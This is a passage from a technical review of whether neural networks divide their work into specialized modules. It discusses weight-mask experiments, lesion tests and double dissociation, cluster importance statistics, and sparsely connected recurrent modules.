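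S2KAN has the higher fidelity in every row, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of rule. On the concrete dataset, the ordinary KAN scores anywhere from 0 to 83 per cent. Bagrow and Bongard note that the score can favour S2KAN when the formulas used for scoring overlap with those it chose from in training. Nobody knows the true structure behind these datasets, so a readable curve may still be wrong.

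One check comes closer to addressing that question. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures. With each recipe held fixed, the ordinary KAN wrongly predicted that 63.5 per cent of recipes would lose more than 1 megapascal of strength as they cured, compared with 8.8 per cent for S2KAN. The ordinary KAN still had a slightly smaller overall error.

Reading a formula from a trained KAN adds further instability. The usual method matches each curve to a known function separately, and several functions often fit one curve about equally well. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to the seed or the training settings often changed the resulting formula. The paper's alternative puts each candidate function into the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps the candidate that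 gives the lowest error. This reduced the median test error across settings by up to 99.8 per cent and made the formulas more consistent. The method is slow because testing twenty candidates for each of ten curves takes 200 short training runs.

Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026), in *KANDy*, argue that deep KANs alone are not enough to find the equations of a dynamical system. Their example is the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, in which one equation contains the product xy. They claim that a KAN cannot reduce this product to one-variable curves, even with multiplication nodes. This claim is too strong, because the KANs in *KAN 2.0* learned xy both with and without such nodes. Their practical complaint that stacking layers of curves obscures the overall equation is fair. Their own method gives a single-layer KAN terms such as xy as inputs, so a person supplies the grouping that a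 tree is supposed to show.

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tested their program on physics equations, which probably provides the best available evidence on recovering known structure, although they counted exact formulas rather than trees. An exact formula implies a correct tree, but a program can group the inputs correctly and still miss the formula, so the rate for trees could be higher. They also report that no single KAN design suits every formula, even with strong penalties on complexity, so their program tries small networks first and adds layers only when those fail.

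### The same tree from different networks

A tree describes the function a network has learned. The KANs and MLPs in *KAN 2.0* had the same trees after training, although KANs store what they learn in curves and MLPs store it in weights. The matching trees are good evidence that both networks learned the structure of the formula, but no evidence that their wiring is alike. The rotated copying network from the first section would pass every test for separate functions even though it has no clusters.

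A network can also have modules that its tree doesn't show. Suppose a KAN computes

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

with three multiplication nodes, one for each product. Switching off one node removes one product and leaves the other two intact, so each node has a distinct job. But no pair of inputs passes the symmetry test, and the tree simply attaches all three inputs to the output. The tests look for groups of inputs that can be handled separately, and these three modules share their inputs.

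Shared inputs are likely to be normal in larger networks. The same pixel can show a cat in one photograph and sky in the next, so an image classifier could have highly specialized parts that all use the same pixels. The trees in *KAN 2.0* and its tutorial *Interprebility 5* are for functions of at most eight inputs, and none comes from an image classifier or a language model. Finding specialized parts in those networks requires looking at their weights and neurons.

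## How can the weights that serve one sub-task be identified?

A group of weights is *necessary* for a sub-task if disabling it stops the network from doing the sub-task. The group is *sufficient* if the network can still do the sub-task with all other weights disabled. Researchers call this deliberate disabling a lesion, a term from the study of brain injuries, or an ablation.

A group of weights can be sufficient for a sub-task without being necessary for it. If a network contains two copies of an adder and either can produce the right answer alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The weights that carry the sum to the output are necessary but not sufficient, because they do no adding.

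### Double dissociation

A group of weights that is necessary for one sub-task may be necessary for all the others too, so testing for specialization requires at least two sub-tasks. Even then, a lesion that harms multiplication but spares addition may only show that multiplication is harder and that any damage would affect it first.

A double dissociation rules out this explanation, because one lesion harms multiplication and spares addition while another does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives a standard example from medicine, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

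But double dissociations can also occur in networks without a module for each task. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections. Damage to these connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, although both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

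Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network that has a single mechanism but still shows them, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network at random many times, some lesions will happen to hurt one task more and others will hurt the other more. A convincing experiment therefore needs repeated runs and a comparison with chance.

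Lesioning one part at a time can also miss parts that work together or can substitute for each other. In the network with two adders, removing any single weight from either adder would leave the answers correct. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied this problem by lesioning every node and link of a small network that played an arcade game, singly and in combination.

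### How to learn a weight mask

A network has far too many possible groups of weights to test one by one. In 2020, Csordás and colleagues proposed learning the group by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. Their procedure produces a weight mask, an on/off choice for every weight:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a sub-task, usually a subset of the training examples, such as the additions in a set of additions and multiplications.
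3. Give each weight a learned number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9.
4. Use these probabilities to draw a random mask, and run the masked network on the sub-task.
5. Adjust the values of l to reduce the error plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l values. The penalty pushes every probability down, so only weights that help with the sub-task keep a high one.
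6. After training, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5 and set the others to zero.

Step 4 uses a formula called the Gumbel-sigmoid. For each weight, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and calculates

s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The program keeps the weight if s is above 0.5. The full formula also divides by a temperature, which Csordás and colleagues set to 1. At the starting probability of 0.9, l is about 2.2. If both random numbers are 0.5, the second term is zero and s is 0.9, so the program keeps the weight. If U₁ = 0.05 and U₂ = 0.9, the second term is 3.35 and s is 0.24, so the program removes it. Each draw has exactly a 90 per cent chance of keeping the weight.

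A tiny change in l almost never changes the result of rounding s to 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent has no direction for improvement. The *straight-through* method runs the network with the rounded value but calculates the gradient as if s had not been rounded.

The rounding matters because a mask with fractional values could rescale the weights and create a function that the network didn't have. An on/off mask can only keep or remove each weight, though this limits the mask less than it seems to.

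The researchers then test the mask and its inverse, which removes exactly the weights that the mask keeps. The weights kept by a mask for addition are sufficient if the network adds well with only those weights, and necessary if it fails to add without them. Testing the mask and its inverse on multiplication shows whether those weights are specialized for addition.

The strength of the penalty, α, also affects which weights are identified. If α is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and the sub-tasks appear to share more weights than they do. Setting it too high removes weights that matter. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the full task, raised α until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it slightly. The resulting masks were stable. For image classes, two masks trained separately for the same sub-task had 93 per cent of their combined weights in common.

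### Why mask weights and not neurons?

Csordás and colleagues describe neurons as little more than wires, because the computation happens in the weights. Two sub-tasks can therefore share a neuron without sharing any weights. Suppose a hidden neuron computes h = x₁ + x₂ and feeds two outputs, y₁ and y₂. One task supplies x₁, sets x₂ to zero and reads y₁. The other supplies x₂, sets x₁ to zero and reads y₂. Each task uses its own incoming and outgoing weight, so a mask over weights would separate them completely. Silencing the neuron, by contrast, breaks both tasks, so the neuron looks shared.

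Lesioning neurons can still work when individual neurons are specialized. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing the face-selective units of a vision network impaired recognition more for images that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61.

### Addition and multiplication

To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. One network was an MLP with five layers of 2,000 neurons. The other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it remembers.

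In both networks, the two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With the addition mask, the MLP scored 100 per cent on addition and 0 per cent on multiplication. With the multiplication mask, it scored 100 per cent on multiplication and 1 per cent on addition. The MLP with the addition mask usually added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. The masked LSTM tended to give answers that were wrong for both operations.

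The inverse masks gave a less clear result. Removing addition's weights from the MLP left multiplication at 69 per cent, but removing multiplication's weights reduced addition to 20 per cent. The LSTM could do neither operation after either set was removed. Each set of weights was therefore sufficient for its own operation and not for the other, but the sets overlapped too much for a double dissociation.

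### The same operation, learned twice

A second experiment tested whether networks reuse a module when the same operation occurs twice. The networks had to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The MLP received one pair at a time, with the other inputs set to zero, so it could have used the same adder for both. The LSTM received both pairs for several steps and could process them in any order.

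The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed the weights selected by one mask. In the first experiment, "Task A" is addition and "Task B" is multiplication. In the second, "Task A" is a + b and "Task B" is c + d.

| Experiment | Network | A's weights removed: task A | A's weights removed: task B | B's weights removed: task A | B's weights removed: task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | MLP | 13% | 69% | 20% | 17% |
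| | LSTM | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Two additions | MLP | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| | LSTM | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |

The two additions show a clear double dissociation. The networks learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, and separated these two copies better than they separated two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same computation.

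The separate inputs and outputs alone could have produced this result, since removing the weights attached to a and b would break a + b whatever the hidden layers did. To test this, the researchers removed only hidden-layer weights and used the full-task mask for the input and output layers. The LSTM still showed a strong dissociation, with accuracy of 16 per cent on the damaged pair and 97 to 99 per cent on the other. In the MLP, accuracy fell to 7 or 8 per cent on the damaged pair, but it also fell to 62 or 63 per cent on the other.

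With the input and output layers completely unmasked, accuracy was around 90 per cent on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights had been removed. The networks apparently had other ways to compute the answer, so the weights in a mask were sufficient but not strictly necessary to the full network.

To test whether the method can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair in the MLP, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers, which shows that the method can find a shared module when one exists.

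The networks also reused few weights when they learned tasks one after another. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way, so the networks could have learned a new first layer to unscramble the image and reused the later layers. Weight sharing stayed below 20 per cent until the networks ran out of free weights.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network must bring different numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places. A standard network has to do this routing with the same kind of weights that do the adding, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to route.

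### Commands and images

SCAN is a dataset of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. Networks trained on some combinations of words often fail on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer (the design behind current language models) on a random sample of the commands, so that the networks could handle every kind of combination. They then trained masks on restricted sets of commands, such as one in which "jump" appeared only on its own.

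The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from the restricted set. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the action "jump". The researchers infer that the networks had learned separate patterns for particular combinations, because a network with one general rule for "twice" would have needed that rule for the restricted set too. Networks with masks trained on easy school mathematics problems also did worse on hard problems of the same type.

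This inference is weaker than the one from the two additions. The penalty favors the smallest set of weights that can handle the restricted commands. If a network had both a general rule and a shortcut for simple commands that used fewer weights, the mask could keep the shortcut and discard the rule.

For images, the researchers used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes and others on nine, keeping the output connections for the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without its airplane weights, the small network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

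Each class therefore had weights that the other classes did not need. But a mask trained without airplanes scores better if the network never answers "airplane", so training favours removing weights that lead to that answer. The experiment shows that class-specific weights exist, but it probably overstates how neatly the network divides its work by class.

In these experiments, the networks often specialized, using different weights for different sub-tasks, but they also used different weights for the same operation in different places instead of reusing the same ones.

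### Does a mask reveal a function or create one?

The main objection to weight masks is that training a mask can produce an accurate network even when the underlying weights are random. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. The masked networks reached 95.3 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7 and 75.4 per cent for the same networks with trained weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found a subnetwork of a large random network that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

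Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks. If a random subnetwork works with probability q, and a network contains S of them, the probability that none works is roughly (1 − q)ˢ. When q is one in a million and S is ten million, that is about 0.00005. A single layer of 90,000 weights has about 10²⁷⁰⁹³ possible masks. (The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they overlap, so it is only a guide.)

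Choosing which weights to remove is thus a form of training. Searching for a mask that performs addition may create an adder from weights that the full network used for something else.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only half of a network's layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy usually fell only a little, but it fell more when the early layers of a large MLP trained on the two additions were masked. A smaller version of that MLP behaved like the other networks. The researchers also argue that a trained network already contains a good solution, so the mask is unlikely to create another.

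The objection applies less to the inverse masks. Training a mask for a + b does not reward it for leaving c + d intact, yet the network could still compute c + d after the researchers removed that mask's weights. If the mask had merely picked useful parts from all over the network, removing them should have damaged both sums.

### Masks on untrained networks

A more direct reply is to train the same masks on untrained networks and compare the results. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* for networks that had to combine two simple rules. In one task, a network saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth image broke one or both rules.

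Lepori and colleagues trained the networks only on the combined task. They then learned a mask for one rule, such as "inside", and tested the mask on images with an odd one out that broke only that rule and on images with one that broke only the other rule. If a network handled the rules separately, it should contain a subnetwork that does better on its own rule than on the other, and removing that subnetwork should reduce performance more on its own rule.

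They learned their masks with a different method, *continuous sparsification*, which involves no random draws. It multiplies each weight by σ(βs), where s is learned and β grows during training until every multiplier is practically 0 or 1. They applied it to two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and to a language model, BERT-Small, whose task was to check whether words in a sentence agreed in number.

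In all 16 combinations of network, task and rule, the subnetworks were significantly better at their own rule, but removing them had a significantly selective effect in only eight. For example, when ResNet-50's task combined the number of shapes with contact between them, removing the contact subnetwork mainly harmed judgments about contact, while removing the number subnetwork had no clear selective effect. The number subnetworks usually contained 1 to 3 per cent of the weights available to the mask, so a small set of weights was sufficient but apparently not necessary.

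The untrained networks showed why both tests are needed. Masking could again find subnetworks that followed one rule and ignored the other, so finding them is weak evidence of what a network has learned. But removing these subnetworks did not cause the selective damage found in trained networks. In ResNet-50, accuracy was at chance after removal, and in BERT-Small the effect was often the reverse of the one expected. The results for trained networks differed significantly from those for untrained networks in three of six cases for ResNet-50 and in all cases for BERT-Small.

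Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks often break a task into parts and carry out at least some of them in separate subnetworks. The controls support this, but they are more lenient than they appear. An untrained network can't do the task, so it would be expected to fail after a lesion too. The researchers also tried 24 settings for each trained network and rule and picked the one that gave the most selective damage on validation data, but they reused those settings for the untrained networks instead of running a separate search.

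Lepori and colleagues' more positive result is consistent with the finding that networks fail to reuse modules. They tested whether two different rules had separate weights within one task, not whether a network would use the same "inside" detector in two places.

### More recent tests

Researchers still use learned masks. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies Gumbel-sigmoid masks to speech models, and learns masks for the weights and for the connections between components at the same time.

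*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested 75 circuits, which are sets of connections between the components of language models. In models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy on its task. Every circuit also beat 100 random ones of the same size. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the rest. The circuits were thus largely sufficient and necessary for their tasks. However, beating random circuits is an easier test than beating a mask trained on an untrained model. Specialization would also require the model to still perform other tasks after the circuit is removed.

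Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, identified the weights for each sub-task without training a mask. They trained MLPs to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two binary numbers, with separate outputs for each formula. They then silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each formula's output changed. For each formula, they kept only the most influential weights, at most a quarter of those in each layer, and silenced the rest.

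With an L1 penalty on the weights, the subset selected for each formula performed almost as well as the full network on that formula and worse on the others. The drop on the other formulas is weak evidence of specialization, because a weight that leads to the output for ab cannot affect the output for a + b, so selecting weights for a + b automatically cuts off the output for ab. Better evidence comes from the last hidden layer, where each weight's influence was often concentrated on one formula. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that silencing single weights can miss redundant routes and interactions between weights.

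The researchers also tested whether the parts could be reused. They took the weights selected for a + b, converted their output back into binary inputs, and passed it with a to the weights selected for ab. Without any retraining, this combination calculated a(a + b) about as accurately as the full network when the penalty was strong enough, although the researchers had to supply the routing between the parts.

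## Do groups of strongly connected neurons do distinct jobs?

Learning a weight mask requires a known sub-task. An investigator who doesn't know the sub-tasks can instead find clusters of strongly connected neurons and then test what each cluster does.

### Importance and coherence

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) started from an idealized modular network in which the overall task needs every sub-task, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group would damage performance because no other group could take over, and Hod and colleagues call such a group *important*. The neurons in a group would also tend to respond to the same input features, which makes the group *coherent*.

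To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of a group to zero and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. They measured coherence in several ways. One was the difference between the largest and smallest falls in accuracy across image classes. This difference is large if zeroing a group's weights ruins the recognition of cats but doesn't affect any other class. For another measure, they adjusted the pixels of an artificial image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, they probably respond to related features.

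Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the weight graph into 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Matching size and layer matters because removing a large group does more damage than removing a small one, regardless of how its neurons are connected, and some layers are more fragile than others.

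### The Fisher statistic

Each cluster and its 19 random groups can be ranked from 1 (most important) to 20. Hod and colleagues convert the rank to a percentile, p = (rank − ½)/20, and combine the percentiles of all n clusters:

Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A cluster more important than all 19 random groups has p = 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the average, while one less important than all of them has p = 0.975 and contributes 0.03. If clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the expected average would be 0.98. A higher average means that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

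The table gives results for clusters found in the whole network at once. The last two columns use the two measures of coherence.

| Network and data | Importance, clusters from weights | Importance, clusters from activity | Difference between classes, clusters from weights | Response to one image, clusters from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
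| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.13 | – |

When clusters found layer by layer are included, importance was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method. The difference between classes was significant in only two combinations, both for the VGG trained on CIFAR-10. In VGG-16, removing the clusters did more overall damage than removing random groups, but the damage was spread more evenly across the classes. The response to a single image was significant in 15 of the 20 combinations, but in none of those for the small CNN.

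Weak evidence that groups of neurons specialize in particular classes doesn't rule out other kinds of specialization. A group that detects fur or wheels would help with many classes, and removing it would impair performance on all of them. But the importance test can't establish that a group has a distinct job either. It measures what a lesion damages but not what it leaves intact, so Hod and colleagues have no equivalent of a double dissociation.

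Groups of strongly connected neurons came closest to doing distinct jobs in MLPs trained to add two digits squeezed side by side into one image. Almost all the first-layer clusters in these networks responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups were less selective. This suggests that the clusters do distinct jobs, but the clustering method makes this result likely anyway, because it tends to group neurons that have strong connections to the same half of the image.

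### Why a typical cluster can be less important than a random group

The Fisher statistic can be high even when most clusters are unimportant. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an *effect measure*, the average over all clusters of

2x/(x + μ)

where x is the accuracy lost by removing the cluster and μ is the average loss for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference from random groups. For weight clusters found across the whole network, the effect was 1.12 in the MLP and 1.21 in VGG-16, but 0.93 in ResNet-18, 0.84 in the small CNN and 0.68 in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10. That last network had a Fisher statistic of 1.50, well above the baseline.

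Both figures can be true of one network. Suppose, for example, that a network has ten clusters. Four are more important than all their random groups and do twice the average damage. The other six are less important than all of theirs and do a seventh of the average damage. The Fisher statistic is (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10 ≈ 1.49, because the four high-ranking clusters dominate the sum. The effect measure is (4 × 1.33 + 6 × 0.25)/10 ≈ 0.68, because most clusters matter little.

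A cluster might matter less than a random group of the same size if the clustering algorithm collects neurons that the network barely uses, since a random group would usually include a few that matter. A high Fisher statistic means that some clusters are worth examining more closely, but it doesn't describe a typical cluster.

### Wiring compared with activity

Hod and colleagues also clustered the same networks by activity, linking neurons whose responses rose and fell together (or in opposition) across many images. These clusters were no more reliably important or coherent than the weight clusters. The weight clusters had the higher Fisher statistic for importance in the MLP, while the activity clusters had the higher one in the small CNN. The researchers had half expected the weight clusters to do worse, because the weight graph contains no information about the data.

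Activity clusters did clearly better than weight clusters in one case, the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where they scored 2.34 against 1.46 on the statistic for the response to a single image. But this comparison favours activity clusters, since neurons that respond to the same images are likely to share an image that excites them all.

Redundancy could explain some of the results. If several neurons are near copies of one another, clustering will probably group them, and removing them together will do more damage than removing a random mixture. Such a group is coherent and perhaps important, but uninteresting. Hod and colleagues reply that activity clustering should be better at finding copies, yet its clusters were not reliably more important. They also trained VGGs without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies, and report that these networks often scored higher. This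 second result is hard to assess because their appendix gives the same figures for the lesion tests and the image tests on those networks, presumably because one set was copied by mistake.

The method also can't identify which sub-task a group performs or how groups work together. Splitting clusters by layer breaks up any module that spans several layers. The lesions test whether a cluster is necessary but not whether it is sufficient. Shilov and colleagues test both for their groups of neurons in language models, on prompts they had not used to find the groups.

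Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, says that some, but not all, of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent. The effect measures support Filan's more cautious claim.

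### Tests from 2026

More recent results are also mixed. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier into four blocks. They trained some networks with a penalty, proposed by Satvik Golechha and colleagues in 2025, that concentrates the weights inside the blocks. They then measured how much knowing which block is most active reveals about the image's class, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.39 for four blocks. Ordinary networks scored 0.036 and networks with clustered weights scored 0.049, so by this measure the clusters were barely related to the classes. Networks trained to send each image through a single block scored 0.649.

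Lesions gave a different result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block that was most often the most active for it, then removed the blocks one at a time. With clustered weights, accuracy fell by 37.4 percentage points on a block's own classes and 15.5 on the others. In the ordinary network, where the blocks were arbitrary, the falls were 32.2 and 21.6. The clustered blocks were more selective, with a gap between the two falls of 21.9 points instead of 10.6. The gap was only 11.0 points in the network that sent each image through one block, despite its much higher score for class information. A weakness of the clustered networks was that most classes were assigned to a few blocks, especially in the next layer, where the assignments were about as concentrated as if there were only 1.7 blocks.

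Assigning each class to its most active block guarantees some advantage even when the blocks are arbitrary, so a positive gap alone is not evidence of a module.

In *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues compared wiring with activity in language models. For pairs of attention heads in different layers, they used the weights to calculate the strength of the path from one head to the other, and measured how closely the two heads' activity rose and fell together over a large sample of text. Across the whole network, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, a model with the same number of layers and heads. It was higher in parts of the networks, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia's layers and 0.20 in the middle and last thirds of GPT-2's.

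Strongly connected heads are thus not generally active together in these models. But shared activity is only indirect evidence of what jobs heads do, and the measure of connection strength, unlike Wang's, does not correct for the overall size of each head's weights.

### Building the modules first

Training determines which clusters form in a network and how strong they are, so a researcher can't easily tell how strong clusters would have to be to guarantee that they do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by fixing the wiring before training.

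Their network has two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Every neuron connects to every neuron in its own module, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections exists in each direction between the modules. Each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The correct answer is one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit otherwise. The modules could divide this work almost perfectly, with each recognizing its own digit and sending the other a single bit that indicates whether the digit is odd or even.

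For two modules of n neurons, the modularity score Q takes four steps to calculate:

1. Each module has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the modules. The total is M = 2n²(1 + p).
2. Each neuron sends about n(1 + p) connections and receives the same number. The chance model therefore expects n²(1 + p)²/M = (1 + p)/2 connections between any two neurons.
3. Inside a module, the actual number is 1, so the excess over chance is 1 − (1 + p)/2 = (1 − p)/2.
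4. There are 2n² such pairs. Multiplying the excess by 2n² and dividing by M gives

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Q equals ½ − p/(1 + p), where p/(1 + p) is the share of all connections that cross between the modules. Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the crossing connections disappear. With p = 0.11, about 69 connections run in each direction between the modules and Q = 0.89/2.22 ≈ 0.40. With p = 0.01, about six run each way and Q = 0.99/2.02 ≈ 0.49. Even p = 0.25, or 156 connections each way, gives a Q of 0.3, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for meaningful communities.

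### Three ways to measure specialization

Béna and Goodman measured how closely each module was tied to each digit in three ways:

- **Probing.** They froze the trained network and trained a separate one to name a digit from the activity of a single module. A specialized module reveals its own digit and not the other.
- **Ablation.** They trained a new output layer to name both digits from the two modules together, then silenced one module. Losing a specialized module harms recognition of one digit only.
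- **Correlation.** They compared a module's activity across pairs of examples that shared one digit but not necessarily the other. In a specialized module, activity stays similar when its own digit stays the same.

They rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between module and digit and 1 means a perfect link, then subtracted one digit's score from the other's. Suppose a probe of one module identifies that module's own digit correctly 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 37 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If the other module has the same scores with the digits swapped, the network's specialization is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

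Probing can find information that the module holds but the network never uses, and both probing and ablation depend on how well the new parts are trained. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, ran into this problem in an earlier experiment with 100 neurons per module. Retraining the whole output layer gave excellent digit recognition even when the modules' recurrent weights were random. To get a meaningful result, they had to pass each module's output through five neurons and retrain only what came after. In the same experiment, they also used weight masks to count how many of the weights needed for each digit lay in each module.

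### Even strong clustering was not enough

In the 2025 experiments, specialization was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Similarly, in the 2021 experiments, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49 on the retraining and correlation measures. It rose earlier on the mask measure, but not substantially until about Q = 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 could have little or no specialization.

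Some of that sharp rise comes from the scale of Q. Reducing the connections between the modules from 69 to six in each direction removes more than 90 per cent of them, but Q rises only from 0.40 to 0.49. The relationship is clearer when plotted against p on a logarithmic scale. Q reflects the share of connections that cross between modules, but the modules' independence depends on how much information those connections can carry. The task needs one bit to cross, and dozens of connections can carry much more, including the identity of the digit.

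Q also counts all connections equally, whatever their strength. Two networks with the same p have the same Q even if training has made the connections between modules strong in one and negligible in the other. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that a different measure of structure might track specialization better, but they did not systematically test alternatives.

### Scarcity, inputs and time

Besides the wiring, Béna and Goodman varied the number of neurons, the inputs and the outputs. Specialization was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, but which shortage mattered more depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between modules, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, it depended mainly on the size of the modules. A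 large module could recognize both digits alone, so the modules divided the work only when they were too small to do that. In the networks of Shi and colleagues, which had no fixed modules, the penalty that made strong weights scarce increased specialization mainly in the deeper layers.

Specialization also required the two inputs to vary separately. It disappeared as Béna and Goodman made the digits match more often, since recognizing one digit then revealed much about the other. Specialization was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets, presumably because learning to recognize one set helps less with the other.

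A shared output layer also led to more specialization than separate, competing output layers. With competing outputs, one module often determined most of the answers and so learned to recognize both digits. This is a lack of specialization by the measures used, but Béna and Goodman note that one module producing the answer while the other supplies context is also a division of labour.

Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single example. With a fixed image and many connections, specialization fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When the images contained new noise at every step, it kept falling because there was always more information to exchange. When the digits appeared at different times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other one, then switched when its own appeared. A lesion or probe at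 one time step could therefore give a different result from the same test a few steps later.

The experiment trades realism for precision. The networks are tiny, there are only two modules, and the sub-tasks need to share just one bit, which may be why specialization required such extreme separation. A task that needs more communication might require a different degree of separation. The measures also cover only the two built-in modules, so they would miss a specialized group with neurons in both.

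### How the two sets of results fit together

Hod and colleagues asked whether clusters are more specialized than random groups of neurons, while Béna and Goodman asked whether clustering is enough to produce specialization. The answers can differ because a cluster can be more specialized in a sub-task than a random group and still share most of its work with the rest of the network.

The clusters in ordinary trained MLPs are probably too strongly connected to each other to work independently. In the unpruned MNIST networks that Filan and colleagues measured, which were the same size as the MLPs Hod and colleagues tested, more than 80 per cent of a typical cluster's connection weight led out of the cluster. In Béna and Goodman's network with Q = 0.40, only about 10 per cent of the connections crossed between modules, and specialization was still weak. The comparison is rough, because Filan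 and colleagues' networks have 12 clusters while Béna and Goodman's has two, and one figure counts weight while the other counts connections. But the gap is large enough to support the conclusion.

Results are clearer when the groups of neurons are completely separated. *Branch Specialization*, a 2021 article by Chelsea Voss and colleagues, describes image networks designed with some layers split into parallel branches. Related functions tended to appear in the same branch. Neurons in different branches have no direct connections within the split layers, so these networks are closer to Béna and Goodman's extreme case than to the clusters in an ordinary MLP. Voss and colleagues also report evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches. If so, the branches would make an existing division easier to see.

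Near-complete separation would be a poor definition of a functional module, though. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) argues that distinct functions often have to share information, so strict boundaries in the wiring could be counterproductive. Two groups of neurons that exchange a lot of information may still use it differently, and a search limited to isolated clusters would miss them.

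## Can a network be modular when its neurons are not specialized?

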